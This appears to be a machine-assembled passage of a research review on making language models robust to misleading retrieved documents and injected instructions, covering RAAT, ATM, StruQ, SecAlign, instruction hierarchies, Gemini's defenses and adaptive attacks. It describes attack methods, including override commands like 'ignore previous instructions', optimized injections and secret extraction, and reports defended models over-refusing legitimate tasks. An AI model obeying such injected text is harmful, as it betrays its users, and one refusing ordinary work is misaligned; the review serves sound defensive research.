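Training a model to resist bad documents can also make it ignore a good one that contradicts what it learned earlier. For example, if a model learned the old total for *Titanic*, a page with the correct new total looks a lot like an attack, because both contradict what the model learned.

Several training methods could encourage this mistake. RAFT leaves the correct document out of some examples so that the model has to memorize answers. Amiraz and colleagues' hard examples reward a model for answering from memory in half of the cases. Yoran and colleagues saw the problem clearly in a method that doesn't require training the main model. A small second model checked whether the passage supported the answer, and the system answered from memory if the passage didn't. This stopped bad passages from doing harm but also threw away many useful ones.

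To measure both errors, a developer could first ask every question without documents, several times, to find out what the model believes. The questions then divide into two groups:

- **The model is right from memory.** Give it a document with a false answer. The share of questions on which it changes to a wrong answer is the misled rate, *a*.
- **The model is wrong from memory.** Give it a correct document. The share on which it keeps a wrong answer is the stubbornness rate, *b*.

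An evaluation should count refusals separately, because declining to answer may be the best response when two sources conflict. The correct documents should include facts that changed after the model's training, since keeping an outdated answer despite a correct document does the most harm there.

If the document is right in a share *s* of the conflicts that occur in real use, the overall error rate in those conflicts is

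$$s\,b + (1-s)\,a$$

Suppose training cuts the rate at which a model follows wrong documents from 40% to 10%, but raises the rate at which it rejects correct ones from 5% to 20%. If the document is right in half of the conflicts, errors fall from 22.5% to 15%. If it is right in 90% of them, errors rise from 8.5% to 19%. The training reduces errors only when documents are right in less than two thirds of conflicts. It would probably increase errors for a company searching its own well-kept files, but might reduce them for a system reading anonymous web pages.

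Existing tests measure only part of this. Shen and colleagues' scores with correct documents include questions the model could already answer. On general knowledge, Vicuna 33B scored about 54 with no document, so fewer than half of the questions could reveal stubbornness. A five-point rise in the stubbornness rate would lower the total score by only about two points, too little for a 200-question test to detect.

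### Choosing the most harmful of four inputs

Fang and colleagues trained on documents with false answers as well as irrelevant ones. Their method, RAAT, prepares four versions of each question. One has only the correct document. The others add a passage retrieved for a different question, a near miss from the same search, or a correct passage in which they have replaced the answer with a wrong one. Training then works like this:

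1. Compute the model's loss on all four versions.
2. Select the version with the largest loss, since this is the one the model currently handles worst.
3. Add a penalty for the difference between the largest and smallest losses, so that the model doesn't become good at one version and bad at another.
4. Have an added layer of the network identify which kind of noise each version contains, and add its errors to the total.
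5. Update the model, and repeat with the next question.

Steps 2 and 3 give

$$L_{\text{ada}} = L_{\max} + 0.1\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})^2$$

If the four losses are 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, the result is 1.4 + 0.1 × 1², or 1.5. The near misses and false answers were selected most often during training.

Fang and colleagues trained the models on 4,500 questions and tested them on 3,000 others. The table shows Llama 2 7B's F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. Every test included the correct document.

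| Training | Correct document only | With random passage | With near miss | With false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 56.1 | 53.1 | 51.8 |
| Correct documents only | 80.3 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| RetRobust | 80.1 | 79.3 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| All four versions of each question | 85.5 | 85.3 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| RAAT | 87.2 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 86.3 |

A false answer lowered the score by 7.2 points for the model trained on correct documents, 4.6 for RetRobust and only 0.9 for RAAT. Most of the improvement came from training on all four versions, which raised the average score by 6.9 points over RetRobust. Choosing the worst version added another 2.1. But training on all four versions used four times as many examples and raised the score by 5.4 points even in tests without noise, so some of the gain is not resistance to noise.

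RAAT's "worst" input is also only the worst of four that Fang and colleagues prepared in advance. The false passages in training and testing were made the same way, by swapping one answer in a real passage. In the *Titanic* example, the swap left a total that no longer matched the regional figures. Learning to look for such mismatches would be useful, but an attacker could change the regional figures too. Because the labeled answer never changes, RAAT's test can't reveal whether a model has become too likely to keep its answer when it should change it. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) questions whether newer models need methods this elaborate.

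### Training an attacker and a reader together

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, replaced the prepared noise with a second language model that learns to write misleading documents. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the generator, which answers the questions, was Llama 2 7B. After some ordinary fine-tuning of the generator, each round of training had these steps:

1. The attacker reads a question and a retrieved document, and writes several false documents that resemble it.
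2. The generator reads each false document by itself, and the system measures how surprising it then finds the correct answer.
3. The false documents that made the correct answer most and least surprising form a pair. Training makes the attacker more likely to write documents like the first and less likely to write ones like the second.
4. The improved attacker writes new false documents, which the system mixes with the retrieved ones in random order.
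5. The generator trains to give the correct answer from this mixture. A penalty also discourages its predictions from differing between the clean and attacked documents.

The measure of surprise is perplexity. For a correct answer of *T* tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t)\right)$$

where *P*(*aₜ*) is the probability the generator gives to each correct token, given the question, the false document and the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If the false document lowers this to one tenth, the perplexity rises to 10, and the attacker has done well.

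In the test, each model received five retrieved documents and five false ones generated by Mixtral 8x7B, a model not used in the training. The scores are the percentages of responses that contained the correct answer. None of the models had been trained on PopQA, except possibly RetRobust, and no PopQA score is reported for RAAT.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
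| Llama 2 7B | 33.2 | 56.5 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| RetRobust 13B | 50.5 | 66.7 | 49.5 | 48.3 |
| RAAT 7B | 49.8 | 64.0 | 46.8 | – |
| ATM 7B, before the attacker | 49.7 | 66.6 | 46.8 | 42.5 |
| ATM 7B, one round | 53.1 | 66.7 | 47.6 | 51.4 |
| ATM 7B, two rounds | 57.7 | 69.3 | 48.9 | 46.1 |
| ATM 7B, three rounds | 56.1 | 67.9 | 48.5 | 48.9 |

Two rounds of training against the attacker added eight points on Natural Questions but only two to three on TriviaQA and WebQuestions. On PopQA, one round helped more than two or three. The penalty in step 5 also mattered. Without it, the best score on Natural Questions was 52.9. When Zhu and colleagues made it two and a half times as strong, the score fell with each round and ended at 44.4, lower than before training against the attacker.

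ATM's advantage also depended on which model wrote the false documents. When Llama 3 70B wrote them, the two-round model's score on Natural Questions dropped from 57.7 to 48.2, below RetRobust's 52.3. ATM still led on TriviaQA. Llama 3's documents were not designed to defeat ATM in particular, so using a different model to write the documents was enough to remove much of the benefit on Natural Questions.

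### Poisoned documents

Like poisoning attacks, the tests by Fang and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues use false documents, but they place the documents directly in the model's input. A real attacker also has to get the search to retrieve them. The tests are therefore harsher than reality in this respect, particularly Zhu and colleagues', in which half of the documents are false. They are easier in another respect, because the false documents were finished before the test began, while an attacker with access to the system could see which ones failed and rewrite them.

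Attacks on ordinary models still succeed often. In Tan, Zheng and colleagues' 2026 tests, a single poisoned passage misled ordinary RAG on nearly half the questions, and Fasolino's altered passages also caused frequent failures. These results show how much room there is for training to help, but not how much it would. They also aren't directly comparable with ATM's scores, which count correct answers instead of successful attacks. A wrong answer that isn't the one the attacker wanted lowers accuracy but doesn't count as a successful attack.

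Zhu and colleagues' table comes close to comparing random, hard and adversarial training under the same attack, since RetRobust trains on random passages, RAAT on prepared falsehoods and ATM against an attacker. But RetRobust also trains on good search results and near misses, its model is almost twice as large as the other two, and the three methods use different training data. Because of these differences, the table can show which finished model did best, but not which kind of noise was responsible.

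The experiment outlined earlier for finding the best amount of noise could also compare random, hard and adversarial distractors fairly. It would train copies of one model, each on the same number of distractors but of a different kind, with everything else the same. An attacker should keep rewriting the adversarial distractors to mislead the model as it trains.

Every copy would then face the same poisoned documents, written by a model that had no part in the training. An attacker would next get a fixed number of attempts to rewrite the documents against each copy separately. The attacker should plant them in a searchable collection, so that the test measures both how often the search retrieves a poisoned document and how often the model then repeats the false answer. The test should also measure how often each copy ignores correct documents, because a copy that ignores all documents could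 otherwise score best.

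## Injected instructions and attackers who adapt

A poisoned document supplies a false fact, while an injected instruction can replace the user's task with the attacker's. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that asks a model whether an email is trying to sell something. The email ends with a command to ignore previous instructions and output "no". A model can understand the email and still wrongly obey the command, because the command would be reasonable if the user had written it. The model has to learn whose instructions to follow, and it often can't tell from the wording of a command.

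Language models are vulnerable to injected instructions because their input mixes commands with data, as in SQL injection. Ordinary instruction training makes this worse by teaching models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

### Training on simple commands

StruQ marks the data and trains the model to respect the marking:

1. A program puts the trusted instruction and the outside data in separate sections, using reserved tokens as markers.
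2. The program deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't fake the start of a new instruction section.
3. The developer takes an ordinary instruction-training set and leaves half of the examples unchanged.
4. In another quarter, the developer adds an instruction from a randomly chosen example to the data. In the last quarter, a fake answer comes before the added instruction, as if the first task were finished. Examples without any data stay as they were.
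5. The model trains to answer only the original instruction.

The added commands are harmless, easy to produce and unrelated to the task. This noise exaggerates how often injections occur, since few ordinary inputs contain one, but not how hard they are to resist.

Chen, Piet and colleagues tested the method on 208 tasks by injecting a command to print a fixed word. Handwritten attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time against an undefended Llama 7B and at most 1% of the time against the StruQ version. Optimized attacks, which a program revises repeatedly to make them work, did much better against StruQ. TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the command, succeeded 9% of the time, and GCG, which uses the target model's gradients, succeeded 58% of the time. Both succeeded 97% of the time without the defense.

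They attribute this gap to TAP tailoring its commands to the user's task. When TAP attacked the StruQ models, 68% of its commands were closely related to that task, whereas the training commands were random ones from unrelated examples.

### Training on a right and a wrong answer

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely but does little to make any particular wrong answer less likely, because a language model can produce so many different answers. SecAlign therefore trains the model on both a preferred and a rejected answer. In one example, the user requests a Python function, and the data contains a description of the function (testing whether a number is prime) and an injected question (whether dinosaurs exist). The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct.

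The training loss is

$$L = \ln\left(1+e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = \beta\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad g_i = \ln p(y_i\mid x) - \ln p_0(y_i\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the input with the injection, *y* with subscript *w* is the preferred answer, and *y* with subscript *l* is the rejected one. The model in training assigns an answer the probability *p*, and a fixed copy of the original model assigns it *p*₀, so *g* measures how far training has raised or lowered that answer's probability. The constant β is 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to a thousandth of its original value, *m* rises to 0.76 and the loss falls to 0.38.

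SecAlign trains on attacks as simple as StruQ's. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues considered using GCG to find stronger ones, but it took more than 30 minutes per example, far too slow for training.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) later applied SecAlign and an improved version of it to a much larger model. The table gives attack success rates on the same 208 tasks. The optimized attack is GCG for every model except the two smaller SecAlign models, for which it is the strongest of three attacks.

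| Defense and model | Simple attacks | Optimized attack | Optimized attack, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama 7B | 1% | 58% | 97% |
| StruQ, Mistral 7B | 2% | 56% | 99% |
| SecAlign, Mistral 7B Instruct | 0% | 1% | 89% |
| SecAlign, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0% | 8% | 97% |
| SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5% | 53.8% | 98.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5% | 47.1% | 98.1% |

Training on simple commands stopped almost all simple attacks, including kinds that weren't in the training set. It also gave some protection against optimized attacks, which is more than training on random pixel changes did for Goodfellow and colleagues' networks. One likely reason is that a randomly chosen command can already defeat a language model without this training, while a random change to an image usually has no effect.

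The preference training clearly helped. On the two smaller models in the SecAlign rows, StruQ let 27% and 45% of optimized attacks succeed. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues took SecAlign's low figures as a sign that it would generalize to attacks not yet invented. The result on the 70B model is much less encouraging, and researchers have since tried stronger attacks than GCG.

### A shortcut that made the model useless

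Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that SecAlign made Llama 3.3 70B much less useful on AgentDojo's office and banking tasks. Even with no attack present, the share it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The original tests of SecAlign, which used short, general tasks, had shown no apparent loss of usefulness.

Much of the damage came from where the training injections were placed. SecAlign always put them at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input. An agent's input often starts with the developer's general instructions and ends with the user's request. When the user in one AgentDojo task asked the agent to read a file of notices from the landlord and adjust the rent payment, the trained model returned nothing. Jakobi's robot controllers had a similar problem when the simulated noise never varied.

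Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. It also takes both the preferred and the rejected answers from the model itself before training, instead of from an older model. The table shows results for different combinations of these choices. The attack column uses a separate test, SEP, which counts an attack as successful if any of six simple versions of it works.

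| Position of injections | Source of training answers | AgentDojo tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 59.8% | 99.7% |
| End | The model itself | 15.5% | 4.0% |
| Beginning or end | An older OpenAI model | 15.5% | 3.4% |
| Beginning or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 36.2% |
| Beginning or end | The model itself | 84.5% | 4.0% |

Both changes were necessary. GPT-5's answers were high quality, but the model also learned a different style from them and resisted attacks less well. The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to this model, which often failed to use its tools properly before training. Three other models lost one to two points on AgentDojo.

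Training placed commands in only two positions, but the model learned to resist them elsewhere too. When the researchers hid between two and ten versions of a command in the middle of news articles, training reduced the attack success rate from 52.9% to zero. It also raised the model's success rate at rewording commands without carrying them out from 19.8% to 78.9%.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

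An application may take text from more than two sources. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that lets every program run with full privileges, and proposes ranking the sources instead. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's request, then the output of tools such as a web search. When two sources conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

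*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) summarizes the training in three steps. The developers generate artificial conversations in which the sources conflict, fine-tune the model on answers that respect their ranking, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI first did this with GPT-3.5. The 2026 paper extends the ranking to five levels and penalizes a violation more heavily when it overrides a higher level.

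Results against simple attacks are good. When Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, which reportedly had this training, a plain command to ignore previous instructions succeeded 1% of the time. They could not run their optimized attacks on it because OpenAI offers the model only as an online service.

*IH-Challenge* (2026) updates the method with reinforcement learning on conflicts that a program can grade. Although the training was mainly meant to teach the ranking, it also made GPT-5 Mini more resistant to injected instructions on an internal OpenAI test and a public one. The internal test is a fixed set of attacks, so that improvement doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker who adapted to the new training.

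### Reasoning models and inserted tasks

An injection can also give the model a problem to solve. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined such problems with a command that conflicted with the real task, for example to choose option E whatever the question. The problems involved competition mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, matching brackets or simple arithmetic, and each could appear at the start, middle or end of the user's text.

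On a general knowledge test, every type of distractor reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 89.2% to less than 1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%. The difficulty of the inserted problem mattered little, and simple arithmetic often did as much harm as competition mathematics. Its position mattered more. Accuracy fell by an average of 60.4 points when the problem was at the end of the text, 52.5 when it was in the middle and 48.7 when it was at the start. In 75% of the DeepSeek-R1 responses that were led off task, the reasoning followed the inserted problem but the final answer didn't mention it.

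For training, Zhang, Xu and colleagues mixed all five types and all three positions evenly. Several models attempted each example, and the researchers discarded those that every model handled correctly. This left about 5,100 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 1,500 pairs of better and worse answers for preference training. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B:

| Test | No insertion, before | No insertion, after both | Inserted task, before | Inserted task, after fine-tuning | Inserted task, after both |
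|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 84.0% | 82.1% | 4.5% | 55.8% | 57.8% |
| Mathematics | 94.4% | 93.2% | 28.3% | 75.5% | 76.0% |
| Following instructions | 85.0% | 85.6% | 37.1% | 46.0% | 46.8% |
| Using tools | 55.6% | 53.4% | 31.5% | 51.2% | 51.1% |
| Judging answers | 71.2% | 69.2% | 5.8% | 54.1% | 57.3% |

The gains were large, and the model lost at most about two points when there was no insertion. Nearly all of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Unlike in SecAlign, preference training on its own did almost nothing, perhaps because there were so few preference pairs (Meta-SecAlign used about 19,000).

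Other models gained less. The paper reports a gain of 39.9 points in following instructions for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but the model's detailed results for the three types of inserted problem average 18.9%, about two points above its starting score. The same model got slightly worse at judging answers.

Because of limited computing resources, the researchers tested the trained models on only three types of inserted problem (mathematics, programming and logic), always placed in the middle of the text. All three types had appeared in the training data, in the same templates, so the test couldn't show whether the resistance carries over to new types. The researchers also didn't test insertions at the end of the text, which had done the most harm, or try rewriting the insertions to defeat the trained models. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to ignore a varied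 set of known insertions, which is useful but much easier than resisting an attacker who adapts.

### How published defenses fared

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticizes the common practice of testing defenses on a fixed list of attacks that worked against earlier models. It recommends testing with strong adaptive attacks and with human attackers, who regularly find approaches that automated searches miss. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that the designers of several defenses had not tried any adaptive attack.

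*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an evaluation of eight published defenses against injected instructions. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each one. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve defenses and reported success rates above 90% against most of them. Some of the twelve were defenses against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Since then, the strongest attacks on Meta-SecAlign have succeeded more than 95% of the time.

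*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defenses against an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets, learning from each response. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defense configurations, and every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. When ordinary software checked each response before sending it, no secrets got through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works well when the developer knows exactly what must not get out, but it would be much harder to write one that recognizes an email the user didn't want to send.

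### Training against automated attackers

If simple attacks prepare a model badly for optimized ones, a developer can train it on optimized ones. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes this as common practice in industry. An automated attacker finds injections that work, and the developer then trains the model to ignore them. The attacker is often a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and it tends to repeat itself, as Zorz also reported.

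Google DeepMind has published one of the most detailed accounts. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how the company trained Gemini 2.5:

1. Generate many realistic conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to private information.
2. Run several automated attackers to find injections that make the model leak the information, and use these to generate thousands more.
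3. Produce a safe response to each attack by adding a warning to the model's input, and keep only responses that carry out the user's original request.
4. Fine-tune the model on the attacks and safe responses without the warning, and add reinforcement learning.

The company then ran fresh attacks on the new model. In the tests below, the attacker tried to steal a passport number by misusing an email tool or a calendar tool. Only the email tool had been included in the training. TAP and Actor Critic write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search assembles random tokens. Each figure is the share of test conversations in which the best attack worked.

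| Tool | Model | TAP | Actor Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Gemini 2.0 | 99.8% | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| | Gemini 2.5 | 53.6% | 40.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| | Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 59.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by 47 percentage points on average, but TAP still worked nearly every time with the calendar tool. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts with attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi, Lin and colleagues say they would have drawn the wrong conclusion if they had used only this test. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

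Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues cite 2026 studies of this problem by OpenAI and Anthropic. In one of them, OpenAI's GPT-Red automates the search for attacks through self-play, where models improve by competing with each other.

### Simple and optimized attacks compared

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about the difficulty of attacks used in training. For each training example, one model writes candidate injections, the model in training responds, and a third model scores the responses to guide the next candidates. The model then trains on the best of 240 candidates. Compared with training on Meta-SecAlign's simple injections, this method reduced the success rates of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5.

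They also changed the loss. In SecAlign's loss, a fixed copy of the original model reads the input with the injection, so it often gives the rejected answer a high probability, say 90%. Once the model being trained gives that answer only 0.9%, a hundredfold reduction, the loss pushes the probability down less strongly. In SecPO, the copy reads the input without the injection and might give the rejected answer a probability of one in a million. The trained model's 0.9% is still 9,000 times that, so the loss keeps pushing it down. This change cut attack success rates by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

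A defense that stops most standard attacks can still fail when an attacker adapts over many attempts. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded only 2.2% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign, but the success rate rose to 78.8% when an adaptive attacker had 800 attempts at each task. Against SecPO with optimized training attacks, the adaptive attacker's success rate was 8.8%, and usefulness did not noticeably fall on nine benchmarks.

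Most of this evidence comes from one group, since Sizhe Chen and David Wagner worked on StruQ, SecAlign and both successors. An earlier defense in the series also looked strong until new attacks appeared. SecPO's training attacks come from a search much like some of those used in the tests, which may inflate its results. Even so, the comparison supports searching for attacks instead of relying on random commands.

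Results for commercial models also depend on the test. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has additional defenses around the model, was about as secure as their own model when the attacker had 800 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 failed far more often when an attacker could keep trying. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, where the attacker tries six simple versions of an unrelated command, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%. So a model that resists attacks well when using tools may still follow stray commands elsewhere.

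### Does it only chase known attacks?

One objection to this training is that attackers can always switch to a different attack. Shi, Lin and colleagues accept much of this, writing that nobody can list every possible attack and that training alone can't make a model immune. But they reply that training makes attacks more difficult and expensive, and they judge most other defenses by the same standard.

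SecPO's results support this reply, since 800 attempts achieved far less than before. Google's results are less clear. The training slightly lowered the success rate of the best attack on the calendar tool but didn't make it take longer to find. Developing the attack took 2,160 queries against Gemini 2.5 and 4,320 against Gemini 2.0. An effective attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. If training made such an attack a hundred times as expensive, it would still cost less than $1,000, and the attacker could reuse it on many people.

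How much it helps to make attacks harder depends on the attacker's opportunities. An attacker who can send only one email to an agent they have never tested may well fail. But if they can practice privately on the same model first, the victim won't notice their failed attempts. This is a reason to combine training with limits on what an agent can do after reading untrusted text.

A simple warning can help too. Shi, Lin and colleagues added an instruction after the untrusted text telling the model not to reveal private information. With the calendar tool, this cut TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. The rate was 94.6% on Gemini 2.5 with training alone, and 6.2% with both training and the warning.

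### Refusing too much

The warning can stop the agent from sharing private information even when the user wants it to, for example when an airline needs a passport number. Similarly, a model trained to resist injections can refuse legitimate requests that resemble attacks. *IH-Challenge* therefore measures over-refusal as well as robustness. A model that did nothing would get a perfect score if only attack success were measured. On AgentDojo, SecAlign's 70B model had no successful attacks against it but completed only 6.2% of tasks.

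Meta-SecAlign lets developers adjust the balance between security and usefulness after training. It stores what the model has learned as a small set of changes to the original parameters, which developers can apply at partial strength. In tests on the 70B model, applying the changes at greater strength made attacks succeed much less often and reduced average usefulness only a little.

No setting of this kind resolves the hardest cases, where the user wants the agent to act on a document's contents. The agent that reads the landlord's notices has to take the new rent from the file and change the payment. If the file also contains an instruction to pay into a different bank account, the instruction could be genuine or an attack. The training examples in StruQ and SecAlign don't help with this decision, because their injected commands are unrelated to the user's request and should always be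 ignored. Chen, Peng and colleagues leave such cases out of their definition of the problem.

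## Whether stronger models still need this training

Much of the evidence for noise training comes from small or old models. Yang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on GSM-DC, and RAAT and ATM started from Llama 2 7B, released in 2023. A stronger model may already do what this training teaches. That argument combines the claims that stronger models gain less from special training, are better at ignoring ordinary noise, and are better at resisting attackers. The evidence for each claim is different.

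### Simple and elaborate training compared

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Robust RAG* that special training matters less for stronger models. They trained and tested models on four question sets: Natural Questions, WebQuestions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Most of their training methods gave the model one Wikipedia passage with each question and differed only in how they chose it. In the tests, every model got the top five search results. The table shows average exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. A golden passage is one that contains the right answer.

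| Training | Passage given with each question | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.21 | 34.78 |
| RALM | Golden, leaving out questions that have none | 35.62 | 41.36 |
| Golden | Golden, or the top search result if there is none | 39.34 | 46.01 |
| Top-ranked | The top search result | 41.66 | 49.15 |
| Random | Any search result for the same question | 41.07 | 48.30 |
| Irrelevant | A search result for another question | 39.82 | 45.87 |
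| RetRobust | A top, low-ranked or irrelevant result | 40.74 | 47.82 |
| RAAT | Several kinds, training on the worst | 40.64 | 44.31 |
| IRM | Several kinds, with a penalty for uneven losses | 46.72 | 46.86 |

The most elaborate methods lost their advantage on the newer model. IRM beat top-ranked training by five points on Llama 2 but trailed it by two points on Llama 3, and RAAT did even worse than IRM on Llama 3.

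The gap between the best and worst methods is smaller for stronger models, but it shrinks less than Ding and colleagues report. They say it fell from 21.87% to 7.90% on Natural Questions. These are relative differences that leave out RALM, and the first doesn't match the scores, which give 17.6%. In percentage points, the gap fell from 6.4 to 3.3 without RALM and only from 10.7 to 9.2 with it. Averaged over all four datasets with RALM included, it fell from 11.1 to 7.8 points between the two Llama models and from 3.8 to 2.9 between Qwen1.5 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

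They also compared golden and random passages in models of different sizes, and concluded that golden ones work better up to 3 billion parameters and random ones work better in larger models. The table shows how many points golden training was ahead of random training:

| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +1.01 | +3.05 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.20 | +0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.11 | +0.74 |
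| Mistral 7B | −0.85 | −2.35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.13 | −0.80 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.63 | −1.16 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.74 | +1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.02 | −1.09 |

Most of the differences are about a point or less, and golden training is still ahead on Llama 3 70B, the model with the highest scores. The choice of passage seems to matter little for large models, but that doesn't mean random passages are better for them.

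### How noisy the random passages were

The word "random" is misleading here, because Ding and colleagues drew the random passage from the search results for the same question, so it was usually on topic and sometimes contained the answer. Their irrelevant passage, taken from another question's results, is much closer to what this reference calls a random distractor. This more extreme noise did worse on Llama 3 8B, scoring 2.4 points below the random passage and 3.3 below the top-ranked one.

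About two thirds of the gap between training on irrelevant passages and training on random ones comes from WebQuestions, which had only 278 test questions. On the other three sets, the average scores were 47.3 for training on top-ranked passages, 46.7 for random, 45.6 for irrelevant and 45.0 for golden. Training on irrelevant passages therefore did about as well as training on golden passages, which nearly always contained the answer, but training on top-ranked passages, which were like those in the test, did best.

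More noise did not help the newer model, Llama 3 8B, whose average score fell from 48.30 after training with one random passage per question to 47.01 with three. The same change raised Llama 2's average from 41.07 to 43.76. The tests used ordinary search results rather than passages written to mislead the models, so none of these comparisons shows what a stronger model needs against an attacker.

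### Training still helped

Training may still be worthwhile even if the method matters less. Top-ranked training raised Llama 3 8B's average by 14 points, but much of this gain may come from learning the answer format used in each question set. Answer format probably also explains the untrained Llama 2's score of 2.21, since exact match marks a correct answer wrong if it is written as a full sentence.

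A test on unfamiliar question sets supports this explanation. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B scored 30.0 without training, 43.4 after training on that set with random passages, and 34.1 after the same training on HotpotQA. Training on HotpotQA raised the score by only about four points, compared with 13 for training on Natural Questions, and that smaller gain might reflect a general skill at using documents.

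Other parts of a large recent model's training can also create a need for noise training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model whose developers added artificial questions answerable from long documents to its training. The model then relied too heavily on any document it received. Its scores on factual questions were 30% to 40% lower with related documents that lacked the answer than with no documents. Training on questions with irrelevant context cut the drop to 10%. Shen and colleagues had seen the same problem in Vicuna 33B two years earlier, and size had not removed it. The remedy was simple, which fits Ding and colleagues' view that strong models don't need elaborate methods.

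### Ordinary search results

Strong models handle ordinary search results fairly well without special training. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave eleven models 1,500 questions with between 5 and 100 passages from Wikipedia. They measured three things:

- **No degradation:** how often the answer with documents is at least as good as the answer without them.
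- **Size:** how often adding documents leaves the answer at least as good as it was with fewer.
- **Order:** how little the answer's quality changes when the same documents appear in a different order.

Every model scored above 80% on all three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%, but the remaining failures still matter. Mistral Large gave worse answers with documents than without on about 14% of the questions, and avoiding those failures would have raised its accuracy by about 12 points.

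Larger models weren't consistently more robust, and Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than the 70B version. This is partly because of how the first measure works. Documents can only make an answer worse if the model was right without them, so if a model knows a share *k* of the answers and documents spoil a share *d* of those, its score is

$$1 - kd$$

A small model that answers 30% of the questions correctly and then loses 30% of those correct answers scores 91%. A large model that answers 60% correctly and then loses only 20% of those scores 88%, even though it keeps a larger share of its correct answers.

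The same measure can hide serious harm in weak models. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered 24.0% of 200 questions correctly without documents and 16.5% with keyword search results. A model that starts at 24% can't score below 76% for no degradation, however badly the documents affect it, because answers that were already wrong can't count as degraded. Among models of up to 3 billion parameters, documents containing the answer turned correct answers into wrong ones about as often as noisy documents did.

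*MUDDLE* tested newer models on much longer documents. Each of its 270 questions has one source document, to which the test adds two or four others of 10 to 40 pages. These are either on the same subject as the source or taken from the distractors for other questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Source only | Two random | Two on the same subject | Four random | Four on the same subject |
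|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

The largest drop is about six points, even though four extra documents roughly triple the length of the input. Only gpt-5-mini clearly lost more from documents on the same subject than from random ones, and each figure comes from a single run. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped far more, by nearly 30 points, on NoisyBench, where a language model wrote most of the hard distractors. A model that does well with documents found by search may therefore still do poorly with text written to distract it.

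### False passages

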